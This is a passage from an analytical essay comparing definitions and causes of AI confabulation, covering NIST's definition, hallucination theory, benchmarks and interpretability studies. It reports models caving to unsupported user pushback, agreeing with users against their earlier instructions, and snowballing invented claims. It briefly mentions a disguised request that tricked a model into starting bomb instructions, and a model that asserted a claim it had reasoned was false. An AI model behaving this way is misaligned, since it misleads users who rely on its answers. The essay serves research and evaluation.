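Contradictions between turns are also harder to detect, since a checker that looks at one reply at a time can't see them. *VISTA* (2025), a paper on checking conversations turn by turn, reports that giving a strong model the full dialogue raised its detection score by 61.2 points. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of contradictions the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Some conflicts are easy to miss even with the full dialogue. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing judge models, includes contradictions that only change a qualifier, such as when the assistant first calls something the "primary factor"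 and later "one of several factors".

### When a model corrects itself

Suppose a chatbot writes that Afonso II's mother was Urraca of Castile, then adds, "Correction: Urraca was his wife. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona." This answer contains two confabulations under a literal reading of NIST's definition, because the first sentence is false and the correction contradicts a previously generated statement. Without the correction there would have been only one, so a company that scored its system this way would be penalising it for correcting itself.

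Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a contradiction only if the answer maintains both claims. Their rule excludes claims that the model withdraws, as well as hedged alternatives, such as dating an object to one period while allowing that it might belong to the next. It also excludes claims made under different conditions, such as saying that an object is on the left from the viewer's position and on the right from its own. They still mark an answer down if the model visibly revises it ("wait, let me reconsider"), but as a different fault.

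NIST's definition should have the same exception, because an open correction makes people less likely to believe false content. The original mistake still counts as false content, since the user may have relied on it before the correction. A correction can also be wrong. If the chatbot had started with Dulce and then "corrected" this to Urraca, the second answer would be a confabulation because it is false, regardless of the contradiction.

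Changing an answer in response to new information shouldn't count either. If a chatbot suggests amoxicillin for an infection and the user then mentions a penicillin allergy, it should withdraw the suggestion. The two pieces of advice don't conflict, because the first was for a patient with no known allergies. Gosai and colleagues similarly count a reversal as a failure only when nothing in the conversation justifies it.

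Cases where a model gives way to pressure are harder to classify. If a user replies, "Are you sure? I thought it was Urraca," and the chatbot apologises and agrees, the chatbot has openly withdrawn its earlier answer, but the user gave no evidence.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 models respond to suggestions made without evidence. They first asked a medical question and offered a right and a wrong answer. If the model chose correctly, they offered another wrong answer in each later turn, and the model could keep its choice or switch. A model with a 10% chance of switching on each turn has about a 27% chance of switching at least once in three turns.

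On questions from US medical licensing exams, the models' final accuracy was on average 16.4 percentage points lower than when they saw all the options at once. The average drop was 32.4 points in another version, where every suggestion was wrong and the model had to keep answering "none of the above". GPT-5.2 was much better at keeping a right answer than at continuing to abstain. On difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, it lost 2.3 points in the first version and 29.5 in the second.

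The model clearly contradicts itself only in the first version, where it chooses one diagnosis and then switches to another. If it instead rejects diagnosis A by answering "none of the above" and later accepts diagnosis B, it may be wrong without being inconsistent, because its first answer applied only to the options it had seen.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models that had abstained would switch to the right answer when it was suggested. The models often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, as high as 50%. A switch to the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised it as right.

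When a chatbot gives way to pressure, its new answer should count as confabulation if it is false, and the first part of NIST's definition already covers that. If the user's suggestion is right, the new answer is true and shouldn't count. The chatbot might also invent a reason for changing its answer, such as having checked the royal records. That claim would be false content even if the new answer were correct.

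The third part of the definition is most useful for conflicts that the model doesn't acknowledge. When the chatbot agrees that the user only has to choose a book, it doesn't withdraw its earlier instruction to register the e-reader. The user may not notice that the two sets of instructions are incompatible. Such a conflict should count whether it results from the model losing track of its earlier reply or from a tendency to agree with users, since the user is equally likely to be misled.

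Fiction is an exception here too. If a model gives a detective blue eyes in the first chapter of a story and brown eyes in the third, it has contradicted itself, but this continuity error doesn't mislead anyone about the world.

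## Do the three kinds of failure have the same cause?

NIST explains all three kinds of confabulation as "a natural result" of how generative models imitate the patterns of their training data. It says the problem matters most in long answers to open-ended prompts and in subjects that require expertise. But the same process also produces correct answers, as NIST acknowledges, so it can't fully explain the failures. Researchers have made the argument more precise for false content.

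### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must produce false statements at a rate tied to its training data. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can determine, such as their example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn a rule for telling that 572 is less than 120,523.

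The argument starts by estimating how much the training data leave out. Suppose a developer collects a million documents, each stating one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once. Those facts account for 20% of the documents, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next document will state a fact missing from the collection. The more facts appear only once, the more are probably missing.

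A model is calibrated here, roughly, if whenever it gives every statement in a group the same probability, that group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. Because of the missing facts in the example, at least about 20% of a calibrated model's output will be statements that weren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them because there are countless lunches that Wilkins didn't have. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

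The full result also subtracts some small corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. If miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.17. At least 17% of the model's statements would be false.

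Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples without errors and that the model writes without a prompt. These conditions are deliberately favourable, since errors in the data or unusual prompts would probably lead the model to make more errors. They also assume that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. This is less favourable because it rules out inference, such as working out from two known comparisons that Anna is taller than Carl.

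The theorem doesn't explain some well-known confabulations. Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear several times in the training data, for example in catalogues and on their authors' websites. They therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles like *Dynamic Canonicity*, and suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They see no statistical reason for arithmetic errors either.

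The argument doesn't depend on calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that any model that makes statements outside its training data will very probably produce some false ones, and that more data alone won't prevent this. But they too assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so their result doesn't apply to conclusions that a model can reliably infer.

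### Telling valid statements from errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the 2023 argument to prompts, to models that can answer "I don't know" and to errors in general. They compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if the examiner treats a high probability from the model as a vote for "valid". The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

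error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

When possible errors far outnumber valid statements, a well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items will get at least about 20% of what it writes wrong.

The factor of two comes from errors making up only half of the test. If there are 1,000 possible errors, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the next item. The model classifies an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1 in 1,000, so it writes the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. Valid statements that the model misclassifies also count double, because a calibrated model gives low-scoring statements as much total probability as they have in real text, and nearly all of those statements are errors.

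A model can do badly on the test for several reasons. One is that arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2023 formula can't show this because it subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each right one. The new bound for arbitrary facts subtracts only 2/364, along with miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the training data grow. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

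In other cases a pattern exists, but the model is bad at capturing it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters is difficult partly because models receive words as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D.

Kalai and colleagues class the letter-counting error as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. Their inequality applies to any output that someone chooses to count as an error, so it can cover all three parts of NIST's definition. But that doesn't mean the three have the same cause. A model may get a birthday wrong because it lacks data, and a question about spelling wrong because it lacks a good method.

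### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that many false answers remain because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave only partial credit.

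A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. (For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 preprint gives 2.) Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will be enough while the most influential leaderboards still reward guessing.

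This argument is about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring systems to measure how much difference the penalty makes. The argument also applies mainly to questions that a model can't answer reliably, so it doesn't explain why a model would call someone Lucas when the document it is summarising calls him Hill.

### Familiar names

Research on the internal workings of models explains some false answers more directly. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked for "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a mechanism, on by default, that makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and Claude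 answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise, the default stayed on and Claude declined. But when they artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known entity" feature may still switch off the default refusal, and Claude produces a plausible guess. Something similar may have happened with Harold Coward, whose name could well have been familiar from ChatGPT's training data, though OpenAI's model may work differently.

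Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. They found the signals using a base model, but the signals also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that chat training used a recognition mechanism the model already had. But the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts.

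### Why models depart from the source

When a prompt includes a document, the model can draw on both the document and what it learned in training. Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, can copy details from the document. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, supply much of the learned knowledge. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, links unfaithful answers to weak copying and overuse of learned knowledge. Li and colleagues also report that models tend to favor learned knowledge over retrieved text.

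In *ReDeEP*'s comparison, the model copied from the document more accurately and added less from its feed-forward layers when it knew the right answer than when it hallucinated. This is evidence against the idea that models ignore documents because they know too much. Gaps in a model's knowledge may therefore contribute to unfaithful answers as well as to false ones.

Models can also rely on a document too much. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes a "shortcut" bias towards retrieved text, even when learned knowledge would add something useful. Training a model to copy documents more faithfully could therefore reduce one kind of confabulation but increase another. For instance, if a document gives the wrong boiling point for water, the model might repeat it.

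The network's design may add to the difficulty. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) points out that a language model processes all its input as one flat sequence, without explicit information about where each token came from. The model has to work out from the text which parts matter, and if its attention heads miss the relevant passage, it is more likely to answer from learned associations.

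Some departures from the source come from the training examples. In the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues, most of the journalists' introductions contained something the article didn't support. As NIST's explanation would predict, a system that imitated the journalists perfectly would add unsupported details just as often. But the systems misused information from the article much more often than the journalists did, and imitation doesn't explain that difference.

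If a model writes 200 words when the user asked for 100, a likely cause is difficulty with counting, as in the DEEPSEEK example. Neither learned knowledge nor weak copying explains the extra length.

### Why models contradict themselves

A model can contradict itself if it is uncertain about an answer and its earlier text doesn't affect what it writes next. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a model names Urraca as the mother of Afonso II 40% of the time, Dulce 30%, Matilda 20% and Teresa 10%. If it names her twice and the first answer doesn't affect the second, the chance that the two conflict is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 70%. The chance is zero if the model always repeats its first answer. It is also zero if the model is certain of the answer, even when the earlier text has no effect.

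Long contexts could make it harder for a model to find and use its earlier statements, but the evidence is mixed. Models became less consistent as the amount of audio increased in the test with recorded speech, but overall scores showed no visible trend in the similar test with written conversations.

Models also tend to avoid contradicting themselves. Anthropic found that once Claude 3.5 Haiku begins a sentence, many features push it to finish grammatically and consistently. In one experiment, a disguised request tricked the model into starting bomb-making instructions. The model had detected the danger earlier, but it refused to continue only after completing a sentence.

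This pressure to be consistent may help to explain "snowballing", in which one false statement leads to others that support it. ChatGPT's repeated claims that Coward's book was real made the conversation more consistent but added more false statements. Snowballing therefore adds to the first kind of confabulation while making the third less likely. If ChatGPT had later described Coward's publications correctly without withdrawing its earlier claim, it would have contradicted itself but given the user at least one true answer.

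Other contradictions have little to do with uncertainty or forgetting. In the e-reader conversation, for example, most of the models agreed that only one step remained. A tendency to go along with users may be enough to explain this, even if the models could still use the earlier instructions.

Predicting one token at a time is not a statistical cause of snowballing, or of confabulation generally. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be expressed as probabilities for the next token. But token-by-token prediction, which NIST uses to illustrate its explanation of confabulation, may cause errors in practice. A model may begin a sentence that has no true ending if it can't do enough computation to predict how the sentence could end.

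### Are these errors inevitable?

Confabulation may be preventable even if it is a "natural result". The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to suggest otherwise, but they warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues (2025) hold that it is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, and only if those models are reasonably well calibrated, as they usually are at that stage.

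They give the example of a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It can do sums and give the chemical symbol for gold, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because it isn't calibrated. OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

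The example disproves the strongest claim of inevitability, but few people would want to use such a limited system. A general-purpose assistant has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Abstaining more often reduces false answers but, past some point, makes the assistant less useful. OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered.

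Looking things up helps with many arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala recommend that systems consult a database of facts as they write. But when a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, and searching won't help a model count letters. With search, the answer also depends on how well the model uses the retrieved text. If a system finds the right birthday but copies it wrongly, missing knowledge is no longer the cause of the false answer.

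The argument that errors are inevitable is even weaker for errors about a supplied document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for them, because a system that can check its output against the document can discard the mistakes. They cite an OpenAI report on GPT-4 in which these errors fell more than hallucinations about the outside world. The same reasoning applies to self-contradictions, since both conflicting statements are in the text. But in practice, the checking software also makes mistakes.

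### How much the causes overlap

The best evidence of a shared cause comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten small models on three sets of questions. One set included questions with no definitive answer. The questions in the other two sets came with text, and for the unanswerable ones, either the passage didn't contain the answer or the researchers had removed a document needed to answer the question.

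Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest score for a token that would begin an abstention with the highest score for any other token, before the model wrote anything. The gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. In each model, the researchers traced the decision to a small share of the network's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it.

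This suggests that a failure to abstain can produce false answers both with and without a supplied document. The details are less certain, because Anthropic found that refusal is on by default, whereas Nguyen and colleagues, who studied different models with different methods, found that the push to abstain comes late. Neither mechanism explains errors the model makes despite having the right information, such as changing Hill to Lucas.

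The other causes also overlap somewhat. Uncertainty about the facts makes both false statements and contradictions more likely, while weak use of the context can lead a model to misreport a document or contradict its own earlier answer. But each cause can occur without the other, as when a model invents a birthday while using its context perfectly, or miscopies a name without any uncertainty about outside facts.

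NIST's explanation is strongest for false content. A model can match the patterns of its training text closely and still get obscure people's birthdays wrong, because the text doesn't contain enough information about them. The explanation is weaker for the other two kinds of failure. People seldom contradict themselves within a paragraph or misname the person they are writing about, so a model that imitated human writing more closely should make these mistakes less often.

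## Can one definition cover all three?

The three kinds of confabulation in NIST's definition don't have a single cause, but in all of them the output conflicts with something, whether the facts, the user's input or the system's own earlier words. Researchers have tried several times to build a definition on this idea, but they disagree about which conflicts should count.

### How often researchers define the term

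For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched 14 databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023. Of the roughly 3,750 records they found, 333 defined AI hallucination, either directly or by citing another paper, but there was no consistent definition. Even within machine translation, researchers described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" or "abnormal and unrelated". The search also returned papers on other subjects, such as patients who hear voices, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten papers on AI hallucination left the term undefined.

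Pranav Narayanan Venkit and co-authors examined 103 papers on language processing in 2024 and also found little agreement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of papers defining the term had been falling since 2021. Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", but only four said their own work had done so.

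Kim and colleagues propose a test to bring some order, but it gives "confabulation" yet another meaning. They ask a model the same question in many wordings and with different settings. If it never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". That term comes from research on people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

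This nearly reverses the narrow definition from the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, in which a confabulation is a wrong answer that varies arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues would call the inconsistent answers about the drug sotorasib a semantic illusion. A model that wrongly names Urraca as Afonso II's mother every time is confabulating in their sense but not in the *Nature* paper's. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

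The new test can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. Kim and colleagues take one right answer as a sign that the model has access to the information. But a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

### Two parts or three

Zhang and colleagues' three types, which NIST's definition resembles, sort errors by what the output conflicts with. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses only two main types. A factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified. A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's input or is inconsistent with itself.

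Huang and colleagues divide faithfulness hallucinations into three kinds. In their example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model answers the question instead. In their example of context inconsistency, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountains. The third kind is logical inconsistency, as when a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 but then concludes that *x* = 3.

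Another survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), describes this scheme as a merger of Zhang and colleagues' input-conflicting and context-conflicting types, with logical inconsistency added. The merger makes the vocabulary harder to follow, because Zhang and colleagues' "context-conflicting" hallucinations contradict the model's own earlier output, whereas Huang and colleagues' "context inconsistency" is a conflict with material the user supplied or the system retrieved.

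Self-contradiction also fits awkwardly under faithfulness, because the answer to the equation conflicts with the model's own working rather than a supplied source. The grouping makes more sense in a conversation, where the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

The two surveys cover much the same outputs. Like Zhang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues count claims that nobody can verify, such as a statement that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. The number of parts in a definition therefore affects how researchers report these outputs more than which ones count. If a single "faithfulness" score combines miscopied documents, ignored instructions and self-contradictions, a developer can't tell from it which problem to fix.

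### Training data as the standard

*HalluLens* objects that both surveys confuse hallucination with factuality. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the model's training data or the input. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may tell a user in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data.

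Conversely, a true answer can be a hallucination. In another of their examples, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is then a hallucination. A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, is also a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.

The researchers separate the two problems partly because they need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less, but it won't have any more information. Supplying newer documents can correct the answer about Tokyo. They also argue that checking facts requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, whereas the training data and the input provide a standard specific to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts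 the same distinction.

The standard is hard to apply because few outsiders can search a model's training data. *HalluLens* therefore relies on assumptions about what the data contains. Its factual questions come from Wikipedia, which most developers presumably use for training, and other questions are about things the researchers made up. The definition also excludes some serious errors. A statement isn't a hallucination under this definition if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a website in its training data isn't hallucinating.

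Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, use an even narrower standard, with the training data as the "sole source of truth". They study differential privacy, a way of training models that helps protect personal details by limiting how much any single piece of text can influence the result. They count every claim the training data don't support as a hallucination, even if it is true, much as Li and colleagues do with answers that are right by luck.

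This definition suits their purpose, which is to find out what a model learned from particular documents. The original training data for GPT-J 6B, the model in their main experiments, are also public, an advantage most researchers lack. As a general definition, it would have strange results. It would count almost everything in an accurate summary of this morning's news as a hallucination, because the events happened after training ended.

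### A definition that leaves the standard open

Liu and colleagues try to accommodate these different standards by letting each tester choose one. Their definition, which they first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, has four main components:

- The reference world, *W*, determines what counts as true. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier conversation) and rules about which states and histories can go together.
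- The view, *V*, is the part of that world that is relevant to the input and available to the model.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes priority when sources disagree.
- The truth function, *T*, labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown.

An output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim *c* for which

*T*(*x*, *c*) = false

where *x* is the input, and *T* depends on the chosen world and policy.

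In Liu and colleagues' Sherlock Holmes example, the reply is that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. If the reference world is only the supplied sentence, which places him at 221B Baker Street, the claim that he has no real address is false, so the reply is a hallucination. The claim that he is fictional is unknown, because nothing in the sentence confirms or contradicts it. If real-world facts take priority, both claims are true.

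Liu and colleagues never count claims they label unknown, but both surveys do. When a model describes the capital of Freedonia, the fictional country from the Marx Brothers film, and adds that it has two million people, Liu and colleagues label the claim about the capital false and the claim about the population unknown.

It also makes some older definitions harder to reproduce than Liu and colleagues suggest. If the training data are the reference world, an invented detail that the data neither support nor contradict should be classed as unknown, yet *HalluLens* counts it as a hallucination. The tester would need a further rule that anything missing from the data is false. Liu and colleagues' example of a company's earnings report includes a similar rule, that the news article describes events completely.

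### Self-contradictions and broken instructions

The definition catches many self-contradictions without any special provision, because at least one of the conflicting claims is false in the reference world.

But the truth function judges claims one at a time. Suppose a model writes that a medieval farmer ate only barley on a certain day, and later in the same answer writes that he ate only rye that day. No record of the farmer's meals survives, so each claim is unknown, and the answer doesn't count as a hallucination even though the two claims can't both be true. A tester could solve this by judging the two claims together, or by adding the model's earlier statements to the history and requiring later ones to agree. The second solution needs an exception for when the model openly corrects itself, as NIST's definition does.

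Liu and colleagues, however, deliberately leave out failures to follow instructions. A summary can be twice the requested length and still contain no false claims.

This boundary depends on which claims the tester reads into an output. When an agent tries to click a "Submit" button that doesn't exist, Liu and colleagues treat the action as a claim that the button is there. One could similarly argue that handing over a summary implies that it meets the user's request. Liu and colleagues accept that whoever designs the test must decide which claims an output makes, so the definition alone can't determine where the boundary falls.

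Their formula also covers errors that their explanation excludes. They want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from an inaccurate picture of the world, and they treat it as a separate problem when training or a prompt makes a model sound surer than it is. But the formula refers only to the output. Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked after identifying the claim as false in its reasoning. The formula would count this as a hallucination, although the model's picture of the world seems to have been accurate.

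### Objections to a single definition

Many researchers think hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, since a model that expressed uncertainty would invent less. Liu and colleagues agree that expressing uncertainty would help but point out that it wouldn't correct the model's picture of the world. If an agent hasn't noticed the "Submit" button on a payment page, it may say that it isn't sure how to finish, but the payment still won't go through. This is a good reason not to rely on abstention alone, but a weaker argument against defining hallucination as confident error, because an agent that says it is unsure isn't hallucinating under Liu and colleagues' definition either.

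Liu and colleagues argue that better retrieval won't fully solve the problem, though others expect it to. In their terms, retrieval gives the model a wider view of the reference world. But they say the model can still misread what it retrieves, and that it has to work out the answers to some questions, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

A more practical objection is that summaries, factual questions and agents need different engineering solutions, so a shared definition has little use. Liu and colleagues respond that the definition helps predict which solutions will carry over. Retrieval works well for factual questions, where documents contain most of what the model needs, but does little for tasks that depend on the current state of a running program. Their response is plausible, though an engineer could probably predict this without the definition.

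Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that no complete reference world exists for general questions. A tester has to use a limited one, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date, so the test measures agreement with that copy rather than truth. If the copy is from June, an answer naming a minister who resigned in September counts as true because the copy still lists the minister as in office.

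One definition can therefore cover most of what NIST includes, but only if it leaves some parts for the tester to specify. Two testers could then apply it correctly and still judge the same answer differently. It works better as a checklist for reporting a test than as a rule for what should count as confabulation.

### Four outputs under six definitions

The table shows how the definitions differ by applying them to an outdated answer about a minister, the reply "Paris" to the question about the document that mentions Mars, an accurate summary that is twice the requested length, and the two accounts of the farmer's meals. It is based on a literal reading of NIST's longer definition.

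| Definition | Outdated minister | "Paris", not Mars | Summary too long | Barley, then rye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *HalluLens* | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues | No | No | Only if the training data don't support its claims | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Depends on the date of the reference | Yes, if the document takes priority | No | Only with an extra rule |

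The definitions disagree on each of the four outputs. NIST and the two surveys agree with one another on all four because each accepts several standards and counts a conflict with any of them. *HalluLens* and Ramesh and colleagues count the farmer's meals because the training data support neither account, not because the two accounts conflict. The *HalluLens* definition covers output that contradicts the user's "input query" but doesn't specify whether that includes a word limit, so it is unclear whether the long summary counts.

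### How the choice changes results

An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows that the choice of definition can change a study's conclusion. Two versions of a model, one trained with differential privacy and one without, wrote articles. Annotators rated claims from these articles separately for whether they were true and whether the source text supported them.

For the 15 topics on which both versions had done badly in an automated check, the average score for truth was 0.18 without privacy protection and 0.17 with it. The average score for support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. A researcher who defined hallucination as false content would conclude that privacy protection had made almost no difference to these articles, while one who defined it as unsupported content would conclude that it had halved the share of acceptable claims. The sample is small, but the same annotators scored the same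 claims for both truth and support.

Public leaderboards differ in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists two under "Factuality and Truthfulness". Vectara's HHEM leaderboard tests whether models stick to a document when they summarise it, and AA-Omniscience is the closed-book test of factual recall described earlier. A model with little knowledge of its own can do well on the first if it copies carefully, while the second mostly tests what the model knows and whether it recognises when it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could therefore improve at faithful summarising while becoming less accurate about facts.

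The ranking of models can change even within one test. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, two versions of GPT-5.5 and one of Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, with GPT-5.5 first at 57%. Three other models had the lowest hallucination rates, namely MiMo-V2.5-Pro and two versions of Grok 4.20, the better of which had a rate of 17%. In another set of the company's results, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

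These results come from the original version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models hadn't changed. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

### How abstentions change the rate

The small model's seemingly remarkable rate of 1% depends on what the test divides by. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, a model that answered 5 correctly, declined to answer 94 and got 1 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 1 in 95, or about 1%.

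*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular people and things, gives a real example. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a response that matched the description of the subject in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined to answer much more often. The figures in the last two rows follow from the others:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching responses | 38.8% | 38.8% |
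| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, out of all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Hallucinated, out of questions answered | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Hallucinated, out of questions without a matching response | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Llama has the lower rate under all three methods, but the margin varies widely. Gemma's rate is 17 points higher when only the questions each model answered are counted, and 47 points higher when only questions without a matching response are counted, which is the closest method to AA-Omniscience's. A company could truthfully report that Gemma hallucinated 59%, 60% or 96% of the time.

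A model can also have a low rate because it often declines to answer. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the benchmark's creators regard as too many for a useful assistant. They suggest that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

Some researchers count any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, in which no supporting evidence is supplied and the only acceptable response is to abstain. A model that answered all 100 correctly from what it had learned in training would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The test measures whether a model abstains when it isn't given evidence, which matters in some applications, but it doesn't measure how often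 the model's answers are false.

Kim and colleagues avoid these problems by reporting uncertain responses separately. They re-examined 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination and found that the detection methods flagged uncertain responses more often than confident errors. A test that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination can therefore make a detector look better than it is, because users need little help to notice when a model admits it doesn't know.

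But Kim and colleagues' own rule can hide confident errors. If a model never gets a question right but expresses uncertainty under any of the tested wordings or settings, they classify the whole question as uncertain. Suppose a model confidently gives the wrong answer, Urraca, to the original question and nine rewordings, but answers "I'm not sure" to a tenth. They would not count this as a hallucination, although ten of the eleven answers would have misled a user. It would be simpler to report how many individual answers were right, wrong or abstentions, so that readers could calculate whichever rate they needed.

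## Do "hallucination" and "fabrication" wrongly treat AI as a person?

Many writers object that terms such as "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. NIST treats inappropriate anthropomorphizing as a risk in itself and lists it under "human-AI configuration", separately from confabulation.

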